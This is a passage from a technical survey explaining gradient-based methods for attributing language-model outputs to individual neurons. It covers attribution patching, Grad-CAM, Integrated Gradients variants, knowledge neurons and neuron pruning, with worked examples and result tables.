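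Most of this dispute doesn't apply to attribution. The target is usually one token's logit on one prompt, and training has not minimized that logit, so we shouldn't expect its gradient to vanish. The sign also matters more than it does in pruning, because it distinguishes a neuron that raised the logit of "Rome" from one that lowered it. Molchanov and colleagues got better pruning results when they ignored the sign.

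In 2022 Neel Nanda applied the same expansion to language models. *Attribution Patching* takes both activations from real prompts, and the baseline is the neuron's value on a second prompt that differs from the original in one respect. The score approximates the result of *activation patching*, another term for replacing an activation with its value from a different run. The gradient has to come from the run that receives the new activation. Backpropagating through the original run estimates whether a neuron was necessary for the answer. Backpropagating through the run on the second prompt, as Nanda does, estimates whether the neuron's original value is sufficient to restore the answer. The two gradients can differ, so a neuron can have a high score in one direction and a low score in the other.

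For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position. GPT-2 XL has 256 times as many neurons as heads, so by the same calculation attribution patching is nearly eight million times faster than patching each neuron at each position. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch whole layers and then look more closely at those that mattered.

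Nanda tested the approximation on GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary gave the apple to". It matched real patching well for individual heads and most whole layers, but badly for the first MLP and for the residual stream as a whole. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best for small changes, and that normalisation means a change's size must be judged relative to the rest of the residual stream. One neuron usually contributes very little of the stream, so the method may well suit neurons, although a test on heads and layers doesn't establish this. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means.

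Syed and colleagues got a less reassuring result in a small model without MLPs. They scored the connections between attention heads on a task of completing Python documentation, and compared each score with the measured effect of patching that connection. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and on average they were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, the scores were good at picking out the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Averaged over three tasks, they did this better than an automated search that used real patching. Most uses of the score only need a ranking, which requires less accuracy than estimating the size of each effect.

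### Grad-CAM

Unlike the pruning researchers, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted to show which part of an image had led a network to its answer. Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, their method, *Grad-CAM* (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), draws one heat map for "dog" and another for "cat".

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the last convolutional layer, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all $Z$ locations, which yields one weight per channel:

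$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right).$$

For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, which the researcher enlarges and lays over the image. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the network after the channel, which makes the same straight-line assumption as the Taylor derivation. They included the ReLU because they wanted only evidence for the class. A location with a negative total probably belongs to some other object, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class.

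The Grad-CAM paper also compared its maps with maps made by ablating the input, which meant covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the score fell. The two kinds of map looked very similar, and Grad-CAM took far less computing time.

The method carries over to transformers because an MLP applies the same weights at every token position, much as a convolutional filter does at every location in an image. Channels correspond to neurons, and image locations to token positions. A token's logit replaces the class score $y^c$, which Selvaraju and colleagues had already allowed to represent a word in a caption. Grad-CAM sums over channels to produce a map of locations, whereas neuron attribution keeps a separate score for each neuron.

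The ReLU is also of little use in neuron attribution, because it would remove negative scores. These identify neurons that lowered the token's logit, which are often worth knowing about. A neuron with a negative activation can still have a positive score if its gradient is also negative, as with the gated neuron that raised the logit of "meanwhile".

### Averaging before or after multiplying

Grad-CAM averages the gradients and then multiplies. The Taylor derivation requires multiplying at each position separately, since each one has its own activation and its own gradient. The order can decide whether a neuron gets any credit. Consider two neurons, each at two token positions:

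| Neuron and position | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Activation × average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A at "France" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron A at "is" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron B at "France" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron B at "is" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A raised the target through its activation at "France" and lowered it slightly at "is", for a total of 1.5. Its average gradient is zero, so averaging the gradients first gives it a score of zero. Neuron B was active only at "France", where its activation made no difference to the target, and the target was sensitive to it only at "is", where it was off. Its total should be zero, but averaging first gives it 2.

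In the networks that inspired Grad-CAM, averaging the gradient before multiplying it by the activation gives the same result as multiplying at each location and then averaging. Those networks average each channel over the whole image and feed the averages straight into a linear layer, so a channel's gradient is the same at every location. In a transformer, a neuron's gradient varies a great deal across positions, partly because later attention heads may not attend to some positions at all. A neuron score for a transformer should therefore multiply at each position first, as Molchanov and colleagues had done for image locations.

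Getting a single score per neuron still requires combining its scores across token positions. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a gradient-based score at each token and keeps the highest. It also tests selecting neurons in Gemma 3 12B by the mean or the norm (a measure of overall size). Disabling the neurons selected either way barely changed the model's performance on the cultural benchmarks. Most of these neurons were in very early or very late layers, unlike those selected by the maximum. The mean may dilute the score of a neuron that matters at only one token of a long question, but that wouldn't explain why the norm also did badly.

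### Neurons that turn images into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of score to individual neurons in a transformer as it generated text. They wanted to explain how a language model trained only on text could describe an image. They cite Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, as related approaches.

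The language model was GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and plain GELU neurons. Its only link to BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without any text, was a linear map. Other researchers had trained this map on captioned images while leaving GPT-J unchanged. The encoder divides an image into 196 patches, and the map turns each patch into a vector with 4,096 entries. These vectors enter GPT-J where token embeddings would normally go. The words "A picture of" follow, and GPT-J continues the text.

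The conversion from image to language seemed to take place inside GPT-J rather than in the linear map. To test whether the map had already turned the patches into something like words, Schwettmann and colleagues found the tokens whose embeddings were closest to each patch vector and measured how well these tokens described the image. The tokens averaged 19.17 on CLIPScore, an automatic measure of the match between a text and an image. This was about the same as the average for tokens closest to random vectors (19.22) and below that for GPT-J's captions (23.62).

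To find the neurons responsible, they gave neuron $k$ at patch $p$ the score

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z^k_p},$$

where $y^c$ is the logit of caption token $c$. They describe $Z$ as the "pre-activation output", which would normally mean the number that enters the GELU, whereas the activation-times-gradient score uses the number that comes out. Since GELU maps zero to zero, both versions estimate the effect of the same zero ablation, but they draw their straight lines through different functions. If the target rises by 1 per unit of activation, an input of 3 gives a score of 3.04 with $Z$ and 3.00 with the activation. For an input of 1 the scores are 1.08 and 0.84. For an input of −1 they are 0.08 and −0.16, so even the sign differs. The choice therefore matters little for strongly active neurons, which are the ones most likely to reach the top of the ranking.

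GPT-J generated each caption by choosing the most probable token at every step, and Schwettmann and colleagues explained only the first noun. If the noun consisted of several tokens, they used the first. They picked this noun because it comes soon after the image, so earlier words of the caption have had less influence on it. In "a man and his horse", the model generates "a" before "man". The gradient therefore runs from the logit of "man" back to activations at the image patches, which the model may have computed in an earlier forward pass.

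Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. To see what each one contributed, Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the unembedding matrix and read off the ten most probable tokens. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, which was active on horses, these included "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the top-scoring neurons produced mainly recognisable words. The words from these neurons matched the images with a CLIPScore of 23.43, close to the score of the captions. The score fell to 21.74 when they paired neurons with images at random.

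Their lists of the top 20 neurons for seven example images also contain some odd entries. One neuron in layer 9 appears in five of the seven lists, although its output vector promotes fragments such as "lihood" and "Advertisements". This may be because the baseline is zero, so the score includes whatever the neuron adds on every image.

The main test was ablation. Schwettmann and colleagues removed neurons in order of score, up to 6,400 of them, which is about 1.4% of GPT-J's MLP neurons. The probability of the noun fell by 80% on average. When they removed 6,400 random neurons from the same layers, it hardly changed. They also let the model write new captions after each round of removals:

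| Original caption | Top-scoring neurons removed | New caption | Caption with 6,400 random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man and his horse. | 100 | the soldiers on the road | unchanged |
| a dog with a cat | 100 | a lion and a zebra | unchanged |
| a man surfing on a wave | 50 | a man in a kayak on a lake | unchanged |
| a cake with a message written on it. | 800 | a cake | unchanged |

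The cake caption stayed the same until 800 neurons were removed, so the number of neurons a caption depends on seems to vary widely between images.

These results show that the ranking contains information about which neurons matter, but the experiment removed neurons in large groups, so it can't establish that any single score was close to the effect of removing that neuron. Random neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, since many of them are nearly inactive on a given image. The study doesn't include a ranking by activation alone, which would have been a harder test.

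Schwettmann and colleagues call the score "a rough heuristic". They studied only one model and left open whether similar neurons would appear with a different image encoder or with speech. They also didn't investigate how earlier parts of the network build the concept that makes a neuron respond.

### Scores without gradients

Some later work on image-and-text models does not use gradients. Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose NAM, a method for models that produce both text and images. Their main example is GILL, which combines a language model with an image encoder and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They object that gradient methods and ablation require extensive forward and backward passes, which take time and storage, and that the extra image components increase this burden.

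For text, NAM starts from direct logit attribution without the normalisation. To select neurons that are specific to one concept, Fang and colleagues then set the score to zero unless the token is the one the neuron promotes most in the vocabulary. If a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "dog" and 2.1 to the logit of "dogs", its score for "dog" is zero.

A neuron can also affect the output through later layers, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the direct score leaves this out. As a substitute they use the size of the activation, on the assumption that a very active neuron may well have a large indirect effect. If $s_u$ is now the direct score, the final score is

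$$\hat{s}_u = \max\left\{\frac{e^{s_u}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}},\ \frac{e^{a_u}}{\sum_v e^{a_v}}\right\},$$

where the sums run over all neurons in all layers.

For images, a segmentation program first finds the region that contains an object, such as a dog, so that the background doesn't influence the result. Another program estimates how much each coordinate of the language model's final vector contributed to that region. NAM multiplies these estimates by the neuron's output vector and activation, using them in place of the unembedding vector it uses for text. Fang and colleagues found that the neurons that scored highest for the word "dog" were typically not those that scored highest for a picture of a dog.

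How much computation NAM saves depends on the method it is compared with. Ablation needs a run for every neuron, and Integrated Gradients needs several backward passes. For a text token, activation times gradient needs one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so NAM saves little time over it. The saving could be much larger for a generated image, where the gradient would also have to pass through the image generator.

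In exchange, NAM loses information about what later layers do with a neuron's output. The activation term is the same whichever token one wants to explain, so a neuron that is very active for an unrelated reason can rank highly for every token. The exponential also favours positive activations, so in a gated model this term would be close to zero for a neuron with an activation of −11.4, even if the neuron had a large effect.

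*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gradient contributes a good deal. The study searches for groups of neurons, called communities, using the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. When neurons were scored by activation multiplied by the size of the gradient, the first 10,000 communities reached 9.94% on the study's measure of coverage. Gradients alone reached 6.31%. The size of the activation alone reached 2.72%, and weighting it by the length of the neuron's output vector gave almost the same result, 2.74%. Communities with shuffled members did slightly better than any activation-only score. The activation-only scores differ from NAM's, which also uses the token's unembedding vector, but they are close to the part of NAM that stands in for indirect effects.

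## Integrated Gradients applied to neurons inside the model

The activation-times-gradient score uses the gradient at a single point, the neuron's actual activation. If the target has levelled off there, the score is zero, even if the neuron did a lot to raise the target. *Integrated Gradients* instead averages the gradient over many points between the baseline and the actual value. Its inventors designed it for a network's inputs, such as pixels or token embeddings. Researchers have since adapted it to internal neurons in several ways, and these versions can give the same neuron different scores.

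### The method for inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives zero.

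Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $x'$ that carries no information, such as a black image or, for text, embedding vectors filled with zeros. (Here $x$ is the network's whole input.) It then moves to the actual input $x$ along a straight line, changing all coordinates in step. Write $g_i(\alpha)$ for the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ at the point that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along this line. The score of coordinate $i$ is

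$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and takes the mean. Sundararajan and colleagues say this usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

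The scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the output. This is the conservation property, which the Integrated Gradients literature calls completeness. It follows from the chain rule, which gives the rate at which the output changes along the path:

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. With a finite number of points, the two sides match only approximately.

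By the same argument, any smooth path from the baseline to the input conserves the total, but different paths may divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. They also claimed that no other single path always gives such inputs equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves that the method is unique under other sets of assumptions. These results concern inputs, and Arora and colleagues point out that the versions for internal neurons need not satisfy the same axioms.

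### Why the path is ambiguous for neurons

We can change a network's inputs independently, but its activations depend on earlier computations. To move a neuron from its baseline to its actual value, a researcher can either change the input and recompute the activation, or overwrite the activation directly. A researcher who overwrites activations must also decide whether to change one neuron at a time or many together.

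Suppose that two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and that the target is

$$f = \min(1, a+b).$$

Both activations are 1 and both baselines are 0, so the target is 1.

If we move only the first neuron, $b$ stays at 1 while $a$ goes from 0 to 1. Their sum is never less than 1, so the target stays at 1 and the gradient is zero along the whole path. The first neuron gets a score of 0, and by the same reasoning so does the second.

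If we move both neurons together, each has the value $\alpha$ and the target is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each neuron is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1.

Both results are consistent with ablation. Removing either neuron alone leaves the target at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Activation times gradient gives each neuron a score of 0, because $a + b = 2$ is on the flat part of the function, and this matches the effect of removing one neuron. Integrated Gradients gives each neuron 0.5, which is its share of the joint effect.

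Moving the neurons one at a time gives the full score of 1 to whichever moves first. Averaging over the possible orders again gives 0.5 each in this case, but it doesn't always agree with the straight path. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while averaging over orders gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

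The same example shows the error from using few steps. With five points, at $\alpha = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and 1, only the first two are on the sloping part. Each neuron then gets a score of 0.4, so the scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, change the input and let the neurons follow. Their score, *conductance*, is the part of the inputs' Integrated Gradients that passes through a given neuron:

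$$\text{Cond}_u = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}\,\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The first derivative is the output's sensitivity to the neuron, and the second is the neuron's sensitivity to input $i$. Computing the neuron's sensitivity for every pair of neuron and input takes a lot of compute. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation didn't scale well, and they limited one experiment to 100 images.

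Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that most of this work is unnecessary. If we move the sum inside the integral, the terms that involve the inputs combine into $da_u/d\alpha$, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path:

$$\text{Cond}_u = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}\,\frac{da_u}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{k}\left(a_u^{(k)} - a_u^{(k-1)}\right).$$

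Here $a_u^{(k)}$ is the neuron's activation when the input is $k/m$ of the way from the baseline. The calculation takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the baseline input and store the activations.
2. Move the input $1/m$ of the way towards the actual input, run the model again and backpropagate from the target.
3. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous run.
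4. Repeat until the input reaches its actual value, and add up the products for each neuron.

This scores every neuron with $m$ backward passes. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this form to score neurons in a cross-encoder, a model that reads a search query and a document together and estimates how relevant the document is.

Conductance moves the inputs along a straight line, but the neurons' activations may not follow one. Suppose an input rises from 0 to 1, and in the two-neuron example $a$ rises to 1 during the first half of the path while $b$ rises only during the second half. The target has already reached 1 when $b$ starts to rise, so conductance gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, even though $f$ is symmetric in them and they end with the same activation. The division of credit therefore depends on how earlier layers respond to interpolated inputs.

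The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if every route from the input to the output passes through the layer. This holds for the layers that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, but not for an MLP layer in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around the MLP. The conductances of the layer's MLP neurons add up to only the part of the change that passes through them, so recovering the full change requires adding the part carried by the residual stream. Adding conductances across all layers doesn't recover it, because the same change can pass through neurons in several layers and be counted more than once.

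Conservation also doesn't guarantee that a neuron's score matches its ablation effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using whole filters as units. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that each method scored highest and ablated them one at a time. The correlation between score and effect was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient, and 0.07 for activation alone. They had warned that such a test favours activation times gradient, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. But if the goal is to predict single ablations, the result still supports using activation times gradient, which also takes less compute.

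Conductance was better than activation times gradient for choosing filters that identify a whole class of images. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained small classifiers on the chosen filters, using four sets of five classes each. With five filters, average accuracy was 68.85% for conductance and 56.94% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the averages were closer, at 87.79% and 84.39%.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether scores predict the effect of removing neurons in groups. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they ablated the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the result with the sum of the scores. In one layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for activation times gradient. In another, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. They note that conservation applies to ablating a whole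 layer, not a subset of its neurons. They still advise against activation times gradient in most cases, because it fails where the target has levelled off. They don't expect the close match in this small network to hold generally.

### Averaging gradients over blended inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also run the model on inputs between the baseline and the original. They work with two prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and blend their token embeddings. The blends needn't correspond to any actual words. Hanna and colleagues scored connections between attention heads and MLPs, but the method also works for neurons, and Arora and colleagues call it *IG-inputs*:

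$$s_u = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial y(x^{(k)})}{\partial a_u},$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th blend. The formula multiplies the neuron's total change by its average gradient, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the change at that step before adding. The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate along the path.

When the neuron's rate of change varies along the path, the two scores can differ considerably. Suppose an input goes from 0 to 2, a neuron computes $a = \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and the target is $\min(a, 0.5)$. The neuron stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1. The target stops rising when $a$ reaches 0.5, three-quarters of the way along. Conductance gives 0.5, which is the actual change in the target. IG-inputs multiplies the neuron's total change of 1 by the average gradient of 0.75, which gives 0.75. This score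 is higher because the average includes the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1 but the neuron isn't changing.

IG-inputs therefore doesn't generally conserve the total, even in a layer that every route passes through. Arora and colleagues call the path integral misspecified but accept IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation when the neuron's steps are roughly equal.

Hanna and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid zero gradients, and five steps were enough for their purposes. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, they used the scores to choose small sets of connections. The sets chosen with IG-inputs preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those chosen with the gradient at one point. Sets chosen by real patching were sometimes better than either.

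Blended inputs also allow KL divergence to be the target. Its gradient is zero in the unaltered run, as described earlier, but usually nonzero on a blended input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers often use KL divergence to judge the chosen set of components as well, so the scores directly optimise the measure used in the test. A good result is then weaker evidence that the same components would look important on a different measure.

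### Moving the activations directly

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the original prompt and overwrite the activation itself with values between its baseline and its actual value. Arora and colleagues call this *IG-activations*:

$$s_u = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{a_u\,=\,a_u^{(k)}}, \qquad a_u^{(k)} = a'_u + \frac{k}{m}(a_u - a'_u).$$

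Marks and colleagues use ten steps and print the formula without the factor $1/m$. Omitting the factor makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change the ranking.

If only one neuron's activation changes, the score approaches that neuron's ablation effect $\Delta_u$ as the number of steps grows, because integrating a function's slope gives the change in the function. Neuron A from the earlier counterexample had an activation of 2 and a true effect of 5, but activation times gradient gave 8. Its gradient is 1 when its activation is below 1, and 4 when its activation is above 1. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is therefore 2.5, and the score is $2 \times 2.5 = 5$.

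However, a single forward pass with the neuron ablated gives the exact effect, while this method needs ten forward and backward passes to estimate it. The method is therefore useful only if it can score many neurons at once.

Marks and colleagues note that the calculation can handle many units in parallel as long as none of them depends on another. Neurons in the same MLP layer meet this condition, so a program can interpolate all of them together, one layer at a time. With ten steps per layer, the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take 320 forward and backward passes.

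But moving a layer's neurons together can give different scores from moving each one alone. The neurons in $\min(1, a+b)$ don't feed into each other, yet each scores 0 when it moves alone and 0.5 when both move. The joint version divides the effect of ablating the whole layer among its neurons, so a neuron's share doesn't measure the effect of removing only that neuron.

The versions for internal neurons compare as follows, for $m$ steps:

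| Version | What moves | What the scores add up to | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input | The change in the target that passes through the layer | $m$ for all neurons |
| IG-inputs | The input | No fixed total | $m$ for all neurons |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | One activation | No fixed total, but each score is the neuron's ablation effect | $m$ per neuron |
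| IG-activations, whole layer | All activations in one layer | The effect of ablating the layer | $m$ per layer |

Marks and colleagues applied their method to features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, a single gradient gave accurate estimates for most features. It underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where IG-activations was much more accurate. Hanna and colleagues found that IG-activations performed about as well as IG-inputs but took longer, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

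Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled version, but they also report that it doesn't appear in recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution. They started with IG-activations in their own work on neurons and later replaced it with a method that needs only one backward pass.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) was an influential early use of Integrated Gradients on language-model neurons. The researchers looked for neurons that express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They used BERT, which fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. Their model had 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and they scored these neurons at the position of the blank.

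The target is the probability $P$ that the model assigns to the correct answer, and the baseline is zero:

$$s_u = a_u\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha a_u)}{\partial a_u}\,d\alpha.$$

Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. They expected this set to include neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, so they repeated the process on several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons found for most of the wordings. They initially required a neuron to appear for 70% of the wordings, then adjusted this threshold for each relation (such as "capital of") in steps of 5 percentage points until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

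They applied this to 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the activation alone as the score. They then set the chosen neurons to zero or doubled their activations:

| Neurons chosen by | Change in the correct answer's probability after setting to zero | Change after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
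| Activation alone | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are average relative changes, so a fall of 29.03% would lower a probability of 60% to about 43%, which would often still leave the correct answer ranked first. Even so, this is a large effect for about four neurons out of 36,864.

Activation is a weak baseline for comparison because the neurons with the highest activations were active on almost any text. Their average activation was 2.47 on web text that mentioned both parts of a fact and 2.24 on random text. For the neurons that Integrated Gradients selected, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02. The two neurons for Dublin had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence that called it the capital and largest city of Ireland, and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination.

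This is evidence that the neurons respond to more than the names in the sentence. It is harder to establish whether they store the fact. The filter keeps any neuron that helps with most wordings, and the wordings share more than the fact, such as the need for a city name, so a neuron that promotes city names could pass. Facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09. So some of the neurons probably have more to do with the relation "capital of" than with Ireland or Dublin. Zeroing a neuron shows that the model uses it to produce the answer, but a neuron can contribute to the answer without storing the fact.

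It is also unclear which version of Integrated Gradients produced these scores. The formula changes a single neuron, so the exact integral equals the fall in probability when that neuron is set to zero. But scoring 36,864 neurons one at a time, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take more than 6.6 million runs. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which would require about half a million runs per second. Changing a whole layer at once would need only 2,160 runs, which is plausible in that time. The program therefore almost certainly changes many neurons together. If so, the reported scores are shares of a joint effect and may differ from the single-neuron effects in the formula.

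### Turning long answers into multiple choice

Dai and colleagues' method needs a single-token target, so it can't directly handle a longer answer, such as a sentence about how cells produce energy. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, avoid this problem by turning the question into multiple choice. Their method, QRNCA, lists the correct answer with wrong answers taken from other questions in the same field and prompts the model to reply with only the letter. It then uses the probability of the correct letter as the target.

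Chen and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B. They used three prompt templates per question and shuffled the options so that no neuron would score highly just for promoting one letter. They computed Integrated Gradients with 16 steps and summed each neuron's scores over the prompts. For each question, they formed a cluster of the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the maximum.

They then lowered the scores of neurons that turned up for many questions. If there are $C$ clusters and a neuron appears in $n$ of them, they multiply its score by

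$$\log\frac{C}{n+1}.$$

With 100 clusters, this factor is about 3.9 for a neuron that appears in one cluster and about 0.67 for a neuron that appears in 50. Chen and colleagues kept at most the top 20 neurons for each question, then removed those that appeared in more than 30% of the clusters. The removed neurons often promoted punctuation, common words or the option letters.

Each neuron's activation in Llama is the product of a gate, which passes through a Swish function, and a second factor, which does not. Chen and colleagues scored the second factor instead of the full activation. With a baseline of zero, this gives the same score, because scaling the factor up from zero while the gate is fixed scales the activation in proportion. Scaling the gate's output after the Swish should also give the same score, for the same reason. They report that using the gate selected worse neurons, which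 may mean that their program scaled it before the Swish.

They tested the method on 552 school-level questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. For each question, they doubled or zeroed the selected neurons and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They divided this by the change on random questions from unrelated fields, so a ratio of 1 means that the neurons have no special connection to the question:

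| Neurons chosen by | Subjects: doubled | Subjects: zeroed | Languages: doubled | Languages: zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement came from removing neurons that many questions shared. Without the logarithmic factor, the subject ratios fell to 2.5 and 1.1. This suggests that an Integrated Gradients score by itself often picks out neurons that help with general parts of the task, such as producing a letter.

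The very large ratios for languages need careful interpretation, since a ratio can be high because the change on unrelated questions is close to zero. In a separate test, changing QRNCA's neurons switched the model's answer between right and wrong in only 12.6% to 24.8% of cases. The neurons for different subjects also overlapped by 35% to 49% for each pair, compared with 2% to 13% for pairs of languages.

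The conversion to multiple choice also means that the scores show only which neurons helped the model recognise the correct option in a list. The model may use other neurons to write the answer itself, and it may recognise an answer that it couldn't have produced. The scores don't explain why the model chose particular words or ordered them as it did.

### Removing neurons with high scores

A neuron can contribute strongly to a wrong answer. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to improve models by removing some of their highest-scoring neurons. The researchers suspected that some of these neurons provide shortcuts, such as linking a keyword to an answer, that work on the training data but fail on a new task.

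For each task, they computed Integrated Gradients scores on ten random examples. The target was the highest logit, so the scores explain whatever the model would answer, right or wrong, and computing them doesn't require the correct answers. They scored each neuron's gate by scaling it up from zero, and averaged the scores over the examples. They then tried removing the highest-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer at a time, and used the correct answers to choose the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy.

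For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on separate test questions changed as follows:

| Task | Original model | Random neurons removed | High-scoring neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 75.19% | 75.19% | 82.35% |
| SST2 (positive or negative sentiment) | 88.87% | 88.90% | 92.14% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 63.54% | 63.54% | 66.78% |
| Balanced COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect) | 88.80% | 88.80% | 95.20% |

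Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B also improved on every task. The results were fairly stable, even though the search used only ten examples to choose among hundreds of combinations of layer and percentage. Over five random draws of ten BoolQ examples, average accuracy was 82.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. Whether the model had answered the examples correctly mattered more. On SST2, using examples that the model had got wrong led to an accuracy of 87.50%, below that of the original model.

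Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so the scores identify neurons that matter for these tasks. The evidence that the removed neurons encode shortcuts is weaker. On BoolQ, for example, removing neurons that push the model towards "yes" could raise accuracy simply by correcting a general preference for one answer. Using a single logit as the target adds to the uncertainty, because neurons that raise every token's logit equally also receive positive scores.

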